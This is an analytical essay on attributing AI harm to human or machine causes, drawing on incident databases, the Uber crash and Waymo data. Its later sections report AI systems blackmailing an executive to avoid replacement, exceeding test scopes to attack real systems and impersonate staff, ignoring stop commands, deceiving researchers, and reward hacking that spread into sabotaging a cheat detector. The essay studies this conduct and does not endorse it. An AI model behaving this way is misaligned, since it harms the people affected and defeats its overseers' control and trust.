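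Christiano calls the event he fears an "AI accident", and in September 2026, when he joined the board, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. "Accident" is accurate in that nobody would have wanted the result. But if an engineer warned a company that a plant had a one in ten chance of exploding within the year, and the company ran it at full speed anyway, we would normally call that decision reckless, even if we also called the explosion an accident.

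## Why shared causes resist being split into percentages

### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

Christiano uses the word "accident" much as AI safety writers have for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, used it for unintended and harmful behaviour by a system, for instance when its designers have given it the wrong objective. Other writers paired accidents with misuse, and in 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this pairing a prevailing approach to AI risk. The pairing is still common enough that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts from it when discussing intent.

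Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that dividing risks into misuse and accidents misses incentives and competition. People who worry about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or cut off access to the technology. People who worry about accidents want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that the harm would be much less likely if one person behaved differently, which is often false. In the race between cities, voters could replace a hasty mayor and find the next one under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

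A structural perspective on AI risk looks partly at how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and it found itself "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". Better engineering would not remove the pressure to keep up with adversaries.

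AI can also change incentives, even if it works perfectly and nobody abuses it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system, so an investigator would find no software failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They compare it to the railway timetables that may have hurried Europe into war in 1914, but historians still argue about the timetables' role.

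There is more evidence that competition makes developers careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development in a game where pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe options. A game is very different from a company, though, and competition can also reward safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all change the outcome.

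### A known side-effect

The computer scientist David Krueger objects more strongly to dividing AI risk into accident and misuse. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Krueger expects companies to release dangerous systems recklessly because the benefits go to them and most of the danger falls on others. He doesn't count this as misuse, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He also rejects the word "accident", writing in the discussion below his post that "A known side-effect is not an accident." The word suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and in his view the risk is painfully obvious.

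Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wants to keep a word like "accident" to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He complained that newcomers tend to assume he means the second, even after he has told them 25 times that he means the first.

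Rob Bensinger, another participant, defended the same line between what developers intended and what they did not. His test case was a would-be dictator who builds an AI to seize power but fails to align it. Bensinger counted this as an accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference if the system ignores them. He also disliked the suggestion to talk about "recklessness" instead. He thought researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning is meant for someone else, and the discussion would drift from the AI's properties to its developers' psychology.

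The argument about connotations can also be made against the word "structural". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind safety paper, said that to him this is the word that sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger conceded this was a good point.

Byrnes made a larger concession, agreeing that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for AGI risk. Suppose two countries at war each use an AGI to help them win, and the fighting between the systems wipes out humanity. Neither system has disobeyed its designers, and Byrnes did not want to call either country's conduct misuse. He still held that the line between wanted and unwanted behaviour is "pretty solid". Krueger thought even that line was less firm than it looks, since it would be odd to say that the designers in the war example intended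 human extinction.

Byrnes and Bensinger are right that the distinction is useful for choosing remedies. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist from using a model, but it does nothing about a model that ignores its instructions. Krueger's complaint is about what developers knew, not what they wanted. He had expressed it better in a comment on an earlier post, using a scale borrowed from law. The scale runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk) and negligence (a risk one should have known about), to accident (which nobody could have been expected to foresee). On this scale, the company that knew its plant might explode and ran it anyway is reckless. Byrnes can therefore keep his distinction without making the company sound innocent.

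### What share of the risk is structural?

Krueger also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". That sounds like a percentage, and Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, had already explained why such a percentage is hard to make sense of. If structure is a perspective, it can apply to any risk, including ordinary accidents and crimes. Asking what proportion of AI risk is structural is then a bit like asking how much of a song's volume comes from the amplifier and how much from the guitar. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, which can be answered, at least in principle.

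Other researchers describe competition similarly to the amplifier comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists race dynamics among its "risk amplifiers", and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms and does not start a disaster by itself. People who rate risks separately can therefore count the same disaster twice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected ratings from 272 experts, one participant changed their scores for competition after deciding that quite severe harms could be traced back to it, including catastrophes from cutting corners on safety. That is a reasonable way to score competition, but a catastrophe caused by an untested system would then count under both competition and system failure, so the two ratings should not be added together.

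Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, offers the fullest account of structural risk, which he defines as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society. He sorts it into three kinds:

- Structural causes come before the AI hazard, as when a company facing strong competition releases a model before testing it properly.
- AI system causes begin with the technology, as when recommendation algorithms gradually push people towards more extreme views.
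- Feedback loops run both ways. Companies hurry to beat their rivals, governments fund them for reasons of national security, and the extra money makes the companies' race faster.

Kilian traces all three sources of risk to trust, power and incentives. His main addition to Clarke and Whittlestone's scheme is feedback loops, which make it even harder to split the risk into percentages. For example, if American restrictions on chip exports led China to build up its own chip industry, and that alarmed the US government, each side's policy is both a cause and an effect of the other's.

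However, Kilian also ranks structural dynamics against accidents and misuse, calling them "a more pressing and near-term challenge" to international security. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that structural risks are foundational to the "character and severity" of accidents and misuse, since part of their danger would then be structural. He is more careful about measurement. He proposes an index of how fast AI is spreading, how deeply companies and armies have integrated it, how well policy is keeping up and how dependent people have become on it, and he says that these measures do not quantify any specific risk.

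The share of risk that counts as structural also depends on how "structural" is defined. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of AI agents as "mostly theoretical" so far, referring to what might happen if agents replaced human workers on a large scale and did the job imperfectly. Someone who counts every shortcut taken under commercial pressure as structural would say that such risks have caused deaths since at least 2018.

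### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how incentives can contribute to what looks like a purely technical failure. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected her in time to stop. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car didn't stop because engineers had turned off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

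Clarke and Whittlestone repeated the example and added that "accident" also describes the crash well. Krueger objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe, and had put looking good first. Clarke agreed that "partly" would have been a better word. He had come to think that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it means to call a disaster "mostly" one of them.

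*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found an even more complicated mixture of causes. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. When it finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the brakes for a full second because Uber was worried about false alarms. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show on her phone.

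Several other things might have saved Herzberg. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber disabled during tests. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. Business Insider reported that this helped Uber double the miles it could log with the same two people.

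The NTSB's account complicates the explanation based on incentives, because it attributes the decision to disable Volvo's braking to a technical problem. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Zwetsloot and Dafoe may be describing a separate decision, about the hard braking in Uber's own software. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency and left Volvo's system on. It could fix the problem once it had a strong enough reason, which suggests that priorities mattered as well as engineering.

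The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported. Anyone who tries to turn this into percentages soon runs out of room. If an attentive operator would have prevented the death, inattention seems to deserve nearly 100 per cent. But Volvo's braking prevented the collision in 85 per cent of the simulated cases, so disabling it seems to deserve a great deal too. (The 85 per cent is not a true probability, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and did not estimate how likely each path was.)

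### Three causes that add up to 300 per cent

The emergency-call tool makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the tool now takes each caller's address from the city's register and a reviewer approves it before the ambulance leaves. An ambulance goes to the wrong street only if three things happen on the same call:

- The record is stale, which has a probability of 0.1.
- The tool gives no warning, which happens with half of the stale records (0.5).
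- The reviewer approves the bad address, as reviewers do with a fifth of stale records (0.2).

Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, so if the city handles 100 calls a week this way, it should expect one wrong dispatch a week.

A natural way to measure how much a cause matters is to remove it and see how much harm disappears. A perfect register would prevent every wrong dispatch, and so would a tool that always warned or reviewers who caught every bad address. By this measure, each of the three causes accounts for 100 per cent of the harm. They add up to 300 per cent because each wrong dispatch is counted three times, once for each remedy that would have prevented it. The vendor can truthfully say that human error played a part in every failure, and the reviewers can say the same of the software.

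Suppose managers put ten times as many calls through the system, and the rushed reviewers approve 60 per cent of the bad addresses. The tool and the register are no better or worse than before.

| Calls a week | Share of bad addresses approved | Expected wrong dispatches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 |

Wrong dispatches rise from 1 to 30 without any change in the software. The extra volume alone would add 9 and the haste alone 2. The other 18 occur only when the two combine, so they can't be assigned to either one. An investigator who opened the 30 files would find a stale record, a tool that gave no warning and a careless approval in each, and might never find the managers' order. That order may still have been right, if the other 900 callers would otherwise have waited hours for help. Arguments about the strike on Minab,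 in Iran, involve a similar mixture of causes.

The tool still matters even though it did not change. A tool that always warned would have prevented one wrong dispatch per week before the managers' order and would prevent 30 per week after it, so their decision made the software's weakness thirty times as harmful.

The estimate of one wrong dispatch in 100 calls assumes that the causes are independent, and in particular that reviewers are just as likely to approve a bad address after a warning from the tool as without one. Automation bias makes that doubtful. Suppose they never approve a bad address after a warning, but approve 40 per cent of those without one. Across all stale records they still approve 20 per cent, which is the rate the city measured. But every address they wrongly approve is now one the tool missed, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, twice the estimate. The lack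 of a warning also partly causes the reviewers' mistakes, which makes it even harder to separate their share from the software's. The NTSB similarly called the Uber operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

A single pressure can worsen several causes at once. If the rush also keeps the clerks from updating the register and a fifth of the records go stale, the expected number of wrong dispatches rises from 30 to 60. The 300 per cent figure requires only that all three causes be necessary, whether or not they are independent. It would fail if the same harm could happen another way, such as a reviewer mistyping a correct address.

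### Equal credit and where to spend money

Some methods make the shares add up to 100 percent. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. For blame, the method adds the causes one at a time, assigns each the extra harm that occurs when it is added, and averages the results over every possible order. When the harm requires all three causes, the last one added gets all of the blame. Each cause comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets an average share of one third.

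The shares under this rule depend on how someone lists the causes, though it might still be a sensible way to split a compensation bill between the register office, the vendor and the reviewers' employer. Suppose the tool was silent because the vendor left an address check out of the basic version and the city declined to pay for it as an extra. Either of them could have prevented the silence, so a lawyer might list two causes where there was one, making four necessary causes with a quarter each. If the lawyer counts the city's refusal as a human cause, the human share rises from two-thirds to three-quarters, although nothing about the ambulance has changed. The rule can also divide the 29 extra wrong dispatches, attributing 18 to volume and 11 to haste, even though the same order produced both.

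The city also can't use equal shares to decide what to fix. Suppose it has 30 wrong dispatches a week and enough money for one improvement. It could halve the number of stale records, which would prevent 15. It could improve the tool so that it misses 40 per cent of them instead of 50, which would prevent 6. Or it could hire enough reviewers to bring the approval rate down from 60 to 50 per cent, which would prevent 5. The Shapley value gives the register, the tool and the reviewers a third of the blame each, but spending the money on the register would prevent more than twice as many wrong dispatches as either alternative. Once the city has halved the stale records, the same improvement to the tool would prevent only 3 wrong dispatches a week.

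## What risk catalogues and incident records show

Several organisations publish percentages of AI risk by cause. Some are based on counts of risks that experts have written about, and others on counts of harmful events, nearly always ones that a journalist has reported. Neither kind of count measures how much harm each source of risk does, so the percentages don't show whether people or machines are the greater danger.

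### Risks that experts have written about

The AI Risk Repository sorts risks by entity, intent and timing. To build it, Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the people who wrote them to suggest others, and followed up the references. They recorded each risk with a quotation and page number, then coded it as the document presented it, without adding their own interpretation. The first version had 777 risks from 43 documents, and a later one had 1,612 from 65. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the current version, which has more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

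In the version with 1,612 risks, the team coded 41 per cent as caused by AI, 39 per cent by humans and 20 per cent as other or ambiguous. It coded 34 per cent as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and 31 per cent as unclear. These shares don't measure which source does more harm, because each entry is a passage in a document, and a danger that has killed people counts the same as one that nobody has ever observed.

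The count also depends on how finely writers divide their subject. Exposure to toxic content makes up more of the entries than cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm do (8 per cent against 5 per cent), although fewer documents mention it (a third against 57 per cent). Presumably some writers split toxic content into many kinds.

The choice of documents affects the results even more. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* reports that the first version attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI and 34 per cent to humans. If the team did not change its earlier codes, the 835 risks it added must have been about 32 per cent AI and 44 per cent human, which reverses the order. The team had read 22 more documents, and that alone could explain the difference, without any change in AI itself.

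The repository is much better as a checklist than as a way to rank risks. A city buying an emergency-call tool could go through its 24 subdomains and find several that nobody at the council had considered, but it could not use the percentages to decide which to worry about. Competition between developers, for example, accounts for only 1 per cent of the entries, but it works mainly by making other risks worse, so that figure is a poor measure of its importance.

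### Events that journalists have reported

A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of real harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it and group it with others about the same event. Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that uses a language model to read these reports and code each incident on the repository's grid. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave the results for 988 incidents. The table compares them with the repository's, as percentages, and omits the "other" codes.

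| Collection | Human | AI | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, 777 risks | 34 | 51 | 35 | 37 |
| Repository, 1,612 risks | 39 | 41 | 34 | 35 |
| Database, 988 incidents | 28 | 71 | 42 | 57 |

The 71 per cent supports the view that the machines are the problem much less strongly than it appears to. The tool coded 416 incidents as intentional but only 289 as caused by a human or by something other than AI, so at least 127 must be both intentional and "caused by AI". It is unlikely that AI systems formed harmful plans of their own in all of these incidents. The "AI" category includes harm that arises when an AI system generates harmful content, so a coder can put a fraudster's fake video, which this report would call misuse, under "AI" because software made it.

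In a newer and larger analysis, the *AI Incident Tracker*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has coded about 1,600 incidents from the same database and classes about half of them as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest category. In an earlier edition, this category accounted for 35 per cent of all incidents and 57 per cent of those from 2025, and about three-quarters of the incidents in it were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. One could honestly report either that AI causes seven in ten incidents or that half of all incidents are deliberate, and readers would draw opposite conclusions from much the same events.

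The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the shares of intentional and human-caused incidents rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to unreliable systems fell. This does not mean that systems became more reliable, because the number of incidents they cause can rise while their share falls. The same distinction between share and number applies to human errors in Keating's argument.

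The reliability of the coding is hard to judge. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared how two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The models agreed with the experts' joint verdict on cause at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But ten incidents is a small sample, and agreement on cause may just mean that everyone applies the same rule. Ten coders could all attribute the Uber crash to "AI" and leave out the company's decision to remove the second operator. Severity is important for ranking these risks, but even the two experts agreed on it only modestly, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

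### How the choice of news changes the ranking

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has much broader coverage, using English and Chinese news to assemble 54,386 groups of reports, each meant to cover one incident. The largest category was unreliable systems, at 20 per cent, followed by the category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, at 18 per cent. The latter is not among the top five categories in the AI Incident Database's 988 coded incidents.

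RiskNet also labels each incident as human or AI in origin. The model that labelled the whole collection was right about 80 per cent of the time in tests, which isn't accurate enough for even a rough comparison if most of the errors go one way. Suppose people caused 60 of every 100 incidents and AI caused 40. If the model labels 20 of the human cases as AI and makes no other errors, the published figures will be 40 human and 60 AI.

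The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies the stories about AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, where AI has contributed to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. By mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in total.

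The monitor's labels cover the type of harm and the system's autonomy, among other things, but not whether a human or an AI caused the harm, so it cannot add a row to the table. The autonomy label is no substitute for a label on cause. For example, one entry concerns a settlement over claims that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health through addictive features. The monitor labels the system "human-out-of-the-loop", which may be true of the software that picks each video, but the label does not cover the people at the centre of the dispute, who designed the features and kept them.

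The OECD monitor also counts warnings as hazards. On 14 September 2026 the new entries included speeches by China's minister of state security and the UN human rights chief, so the total can rise because more officials are worried. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) kept only events in which harm had occurred and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents from the monitor. The OECD calls it a monitor of media discourse, and it seems a good tool for following what the press is worried about.

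An editor's curiosity can strongly affect which incidents a smaller collection contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Of the 25 on political influence, 14 are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around its election and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same search might find as much in dozens of other countries, but nobody has done it.

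Aviation has the same problem, although its safety reporting is much older. NASA runs a voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents and states that the reports cannot be used to work out how often incidents happen, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI incident counts are still reasonable lower bounds for most kinds of harm, since so much goes unreported. That seems right, but we cannot tell from lower bounds which cause is larger. If there were at least 300 scams and at least 100 malfunctions, the true numbers might be 400 scams and 4,000 malfunctions.

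### What companies report about themselves

Companies know about failures that never reach a newspaper, but their filings with the American securities regulator seem to fill few of these gaps. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings, the company involved had itself reported 33, or fewer than 2 per cent. Filings more often contained a general warning about the relevant type of risk. They did so in 67 per cent of cases where a system failed or came under attack, but in only 2 per cent of cases of wider social harm, such as disinformation or the concentration of power.

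The filings also cover deployment less thoroughly. Companies had already warned of the relevant type of risk in 58 per cent of incidents where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24 per cent where they used someone else's. This needn't be dishonest, since companies are legally required to disclose what matters to investors. But anyone who used the filings to find the main source of AI risk would read a lot about faulty software and very little about decisions to deploy it.

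The large AI developers are more forthcoming about misuse. They can inspect accounts on their own services, and since 2024 some have published regular reports on the abuse they find. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 rule-breaking networks since it began reporting publicly in February 2024. The following month Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes Google's allegation that a group used its Gemini model to build fake websites for text-message scams. It also includes a report that accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

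These cases show that both states and petty criminals misuse AI. They are poor evidence of how much misuse there is, because a developer can report only what it catches. If 1,000 scammers use a model and the developer catches 2 per cent of them, it reports 20 cases. If only 500 scammers use it the next year but better detection catches 10 per cent, it reports 50 cases, even though misuse has halved. Developers also can't watch people who download a model and run it on their own computers, as many careful criminals presumably do.

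The Anthropic case shows again that labelling a cause as human or AI explains little. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, so by share of labour the cause was the AI. But the intent was plainly the attackers'. The case was misuse that depended on how capable the system was.

### Driverless cars and their human rivals

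Counts of AI failures usually lack a comparison with human performance. If a tool misjudges 20 emergency calls a year, a city needs to know how many its dispatchers would have misjudged. For most uses of AI, nobody knows the human error rate. Driverless cars are an exception because people drive on the same roads, and injuries and miles are fairly easy to count.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that the cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

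The human rate is about five and a half times Waymo's, so on this measure, and for this task, human error is the larger danger. Waymo did the analysis itself, stands to gain from the result and had to decide which drivers were comparable. But it would have had to overstate the human rate more than fivefold for its cars to be no safer.

This is hard to see from the AI Incident Database. Atherton's list has at least six entries about Waymo. One car reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, another got in the way of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, and floodwater swept a third into a waterway. The database cannot include crashes that a human driver would have had and a Waymo car avoided.

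Yet in the same month as the Fortune report, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. The company's good record is an average over millions of ordinary miles, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle unusual situations. Mistakes may also be repeated across the fleet, because all of Waymo's cars run much the same software. If it misreads a road closure, every Waymo car that arrives may make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who ignores a closure doesn't make the next driver more likely to do so.

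Months before the ban, the incident database had an entry, dated April 2026, for Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. One entry cannot show how often this happens, but an engineer or a regulator could learn from it what to test, which they could not learn from the crash statistics.

The comparison is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three in 270 million miles, too few for a firm conclusion. The comparison also doesn't transfer to other work, such as military intelligence, that lacks driving's huge number of people to compare with and its clear idea of what counts as a failure.

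### War, misalignment and events without precedent

The records are thinnest on military AI. The strike on Minab, which killed people at a primary school, is incident 1492 in the database. Atherton groups it with seven other incidents, including Discord's mistaken ban of more than 8,000 users, under public-sector power and institutional decisions. Incident 1493, in which two chatbots wrongly identified a photograph of the graves in Minab, counts the same as the strike in a tally of incidents.

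That strike is in the database because it hit a school and journalists investigated. If a targeting system sent a missile into an empty warehouse, or an analyst caught an error inside a classified headquarters, there would be no public report for an editor to find. A single entry can also cover many events. The OECD monitor has one entry for Russia's use of new AI-guided drones in Ukraine, regardless of the number of attacks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many among the field's unresolved questions. The small number of military entries is therefore no reason to think that military AI does little harm.

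Misalignment is also almost absent from the incident records. Of the 988 coded incidents, 261 fall under safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and 253 of those involve systems that were not capable or robust enough. Everything else under that heading, including AI that pursues its own goals, accounts for at most eight incidents. By contrast, nearly half of the documents in the repository discuss the danger of AI pursuing its own goals.

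Experts may be worrying about something that rarely happens, or these records may often miss it, as with the emergency calls that a tool closed unanswered and logged as successes. The coded incidents are also only part of a growing database, and some recent entries look different. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop. In late October, during safety tests run by the firm Trajectory Labs, AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch had not approved the attempts on its website or been warned of them, so the testers' decisions played a part. These few cases show that the behaviour occurs outside research papers, but not that it is common.

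The public databases go back about ten years and record no catastrophes such as an AI takeover. That is some evidence against a high risk of takeover, but it does not rule one out. Suppose the minister who had to choose between a 10 per cent yearly chance of takeover and one in 100,000 considers the two equally likely. If the higher figure had applied throughout, there would still have been a 35 per cent chance of ten years without a takeover. Those ten years should therefore lower the minister's confidence in the higher figure from 50 per cent to 26. Even that drop is too large, because Christiano's warning is about systems far more capable than those of 2016 or 2020. If only the past year's systems are similar enough to count, the minister's confidence should fall only to 47 per cent.

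## Experiments on AI systems' own behaviour and on help to attackers

Experiments can produce the kinds of events that incident records miss. Researchers put an AI system in a position to do harm, run the same situation many times and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then change one detail and count again, which nobody can do with an accident. But the situations are artificial, which is the basis of most criticism of these experiments.

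### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In the main scenario, the model had a goal that the company was about to abandon. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon. Nobody asked the model to protect its position. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

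Anthropic attributed the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. The main evidence is what the models wrote before acting, which may not describe what produced the action. The runs without blackmail support the more modest claim that the threats depended on the conflict and the replacement rather than occurring at random.

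The obvious objection is that the scenario resembles a thriller, with the affair and the shutdown turning up in the same inbox on the same day, and that a language model trained on many thrillers may just be continuing the plot. The researchers tested a version of this objection by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test. If the model were only playing along with a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it described as a test. But the researchers did not choose which runs fell into which group, and a run already heading for blackmail may also have been more likely to describe the situation as real.

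Even if the objection fails, the 96 per cent rate alone cannot predict how often office software will blackmail people, because that also depends on how often a model in use meets such a situation, which the experiment could not measure. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a day. At that rate, there would be nearly ten cases of blackmail a day if one task in a million both threatened a model's goal and gave it leverage over somebody, but only about one case every three years if one task in ten billion did. Companies influence how often such situations arise by deciding which mailboxes an agent can read and what it can send without approval.

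### Tests that reached real people

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case in real use of its own models or anyone else's. The 2026 tests are harder to dismiss as fiction, because the testers had not planned some of the harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on). This appears to be the fake-user episode that Christiano described in Toronto.

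*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, besides the AISI case, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

AISI has also studied the behaviour in simulations, where it can't harm anyone outside. It found that GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had presented Astra as good at "respecting task boundaries". A model could respect boundaries better on average and still break this one more often, but AISI's result weakens the hope that such behaviour will fade by itself as models improve. AISI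 also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about graders.

However, these incidents come from tests in which people had told a model to break into something. An agent that attacks a practice network and then a stranger's has exceeded its instructions, which is different from a model that starts a blackmail campaign while sorting invoices. The testers' setup also let the agents reach real systems, and AISI has since changed the security of its test environment. The 2026 evidence is therefore fairly strong for agents that take an assigned task past its limits, and much weaker for agents that pursue some large aim of their own.

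Christiano's argument did not establish whether small tricks develop into broader aims, and an Anthropic experiment bears directly on that question. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the tool in 12 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, it cheated as before, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This is encouraging, but it also means that careless wording in training could do damage that nobody notices for months.

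### The model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed at the end of September that it would not launch the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises an account in *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

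The decision is some evidence that such tests predict how models behave in use, because OpenAI has seen far more of its models' behaviour than any outsider and had strong commercial reasons to dismiss the results. It is weaker evidence that the tests catch everything, because a company would believe a model was safe, and release it, if the model recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

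Withholding a model also affects how to read the incident records. A model that a company does not release cannot cause an accident among customers, so a low count of misalignment incidents in use may partly reflect successful testing. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour was a technical matter, but whether the public encountered it depended on the standard OpenAI set for release. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

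### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

The risk that AI adds to misuse depends on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than without it. In biology, the fear is that a chatbot could replace years of training.

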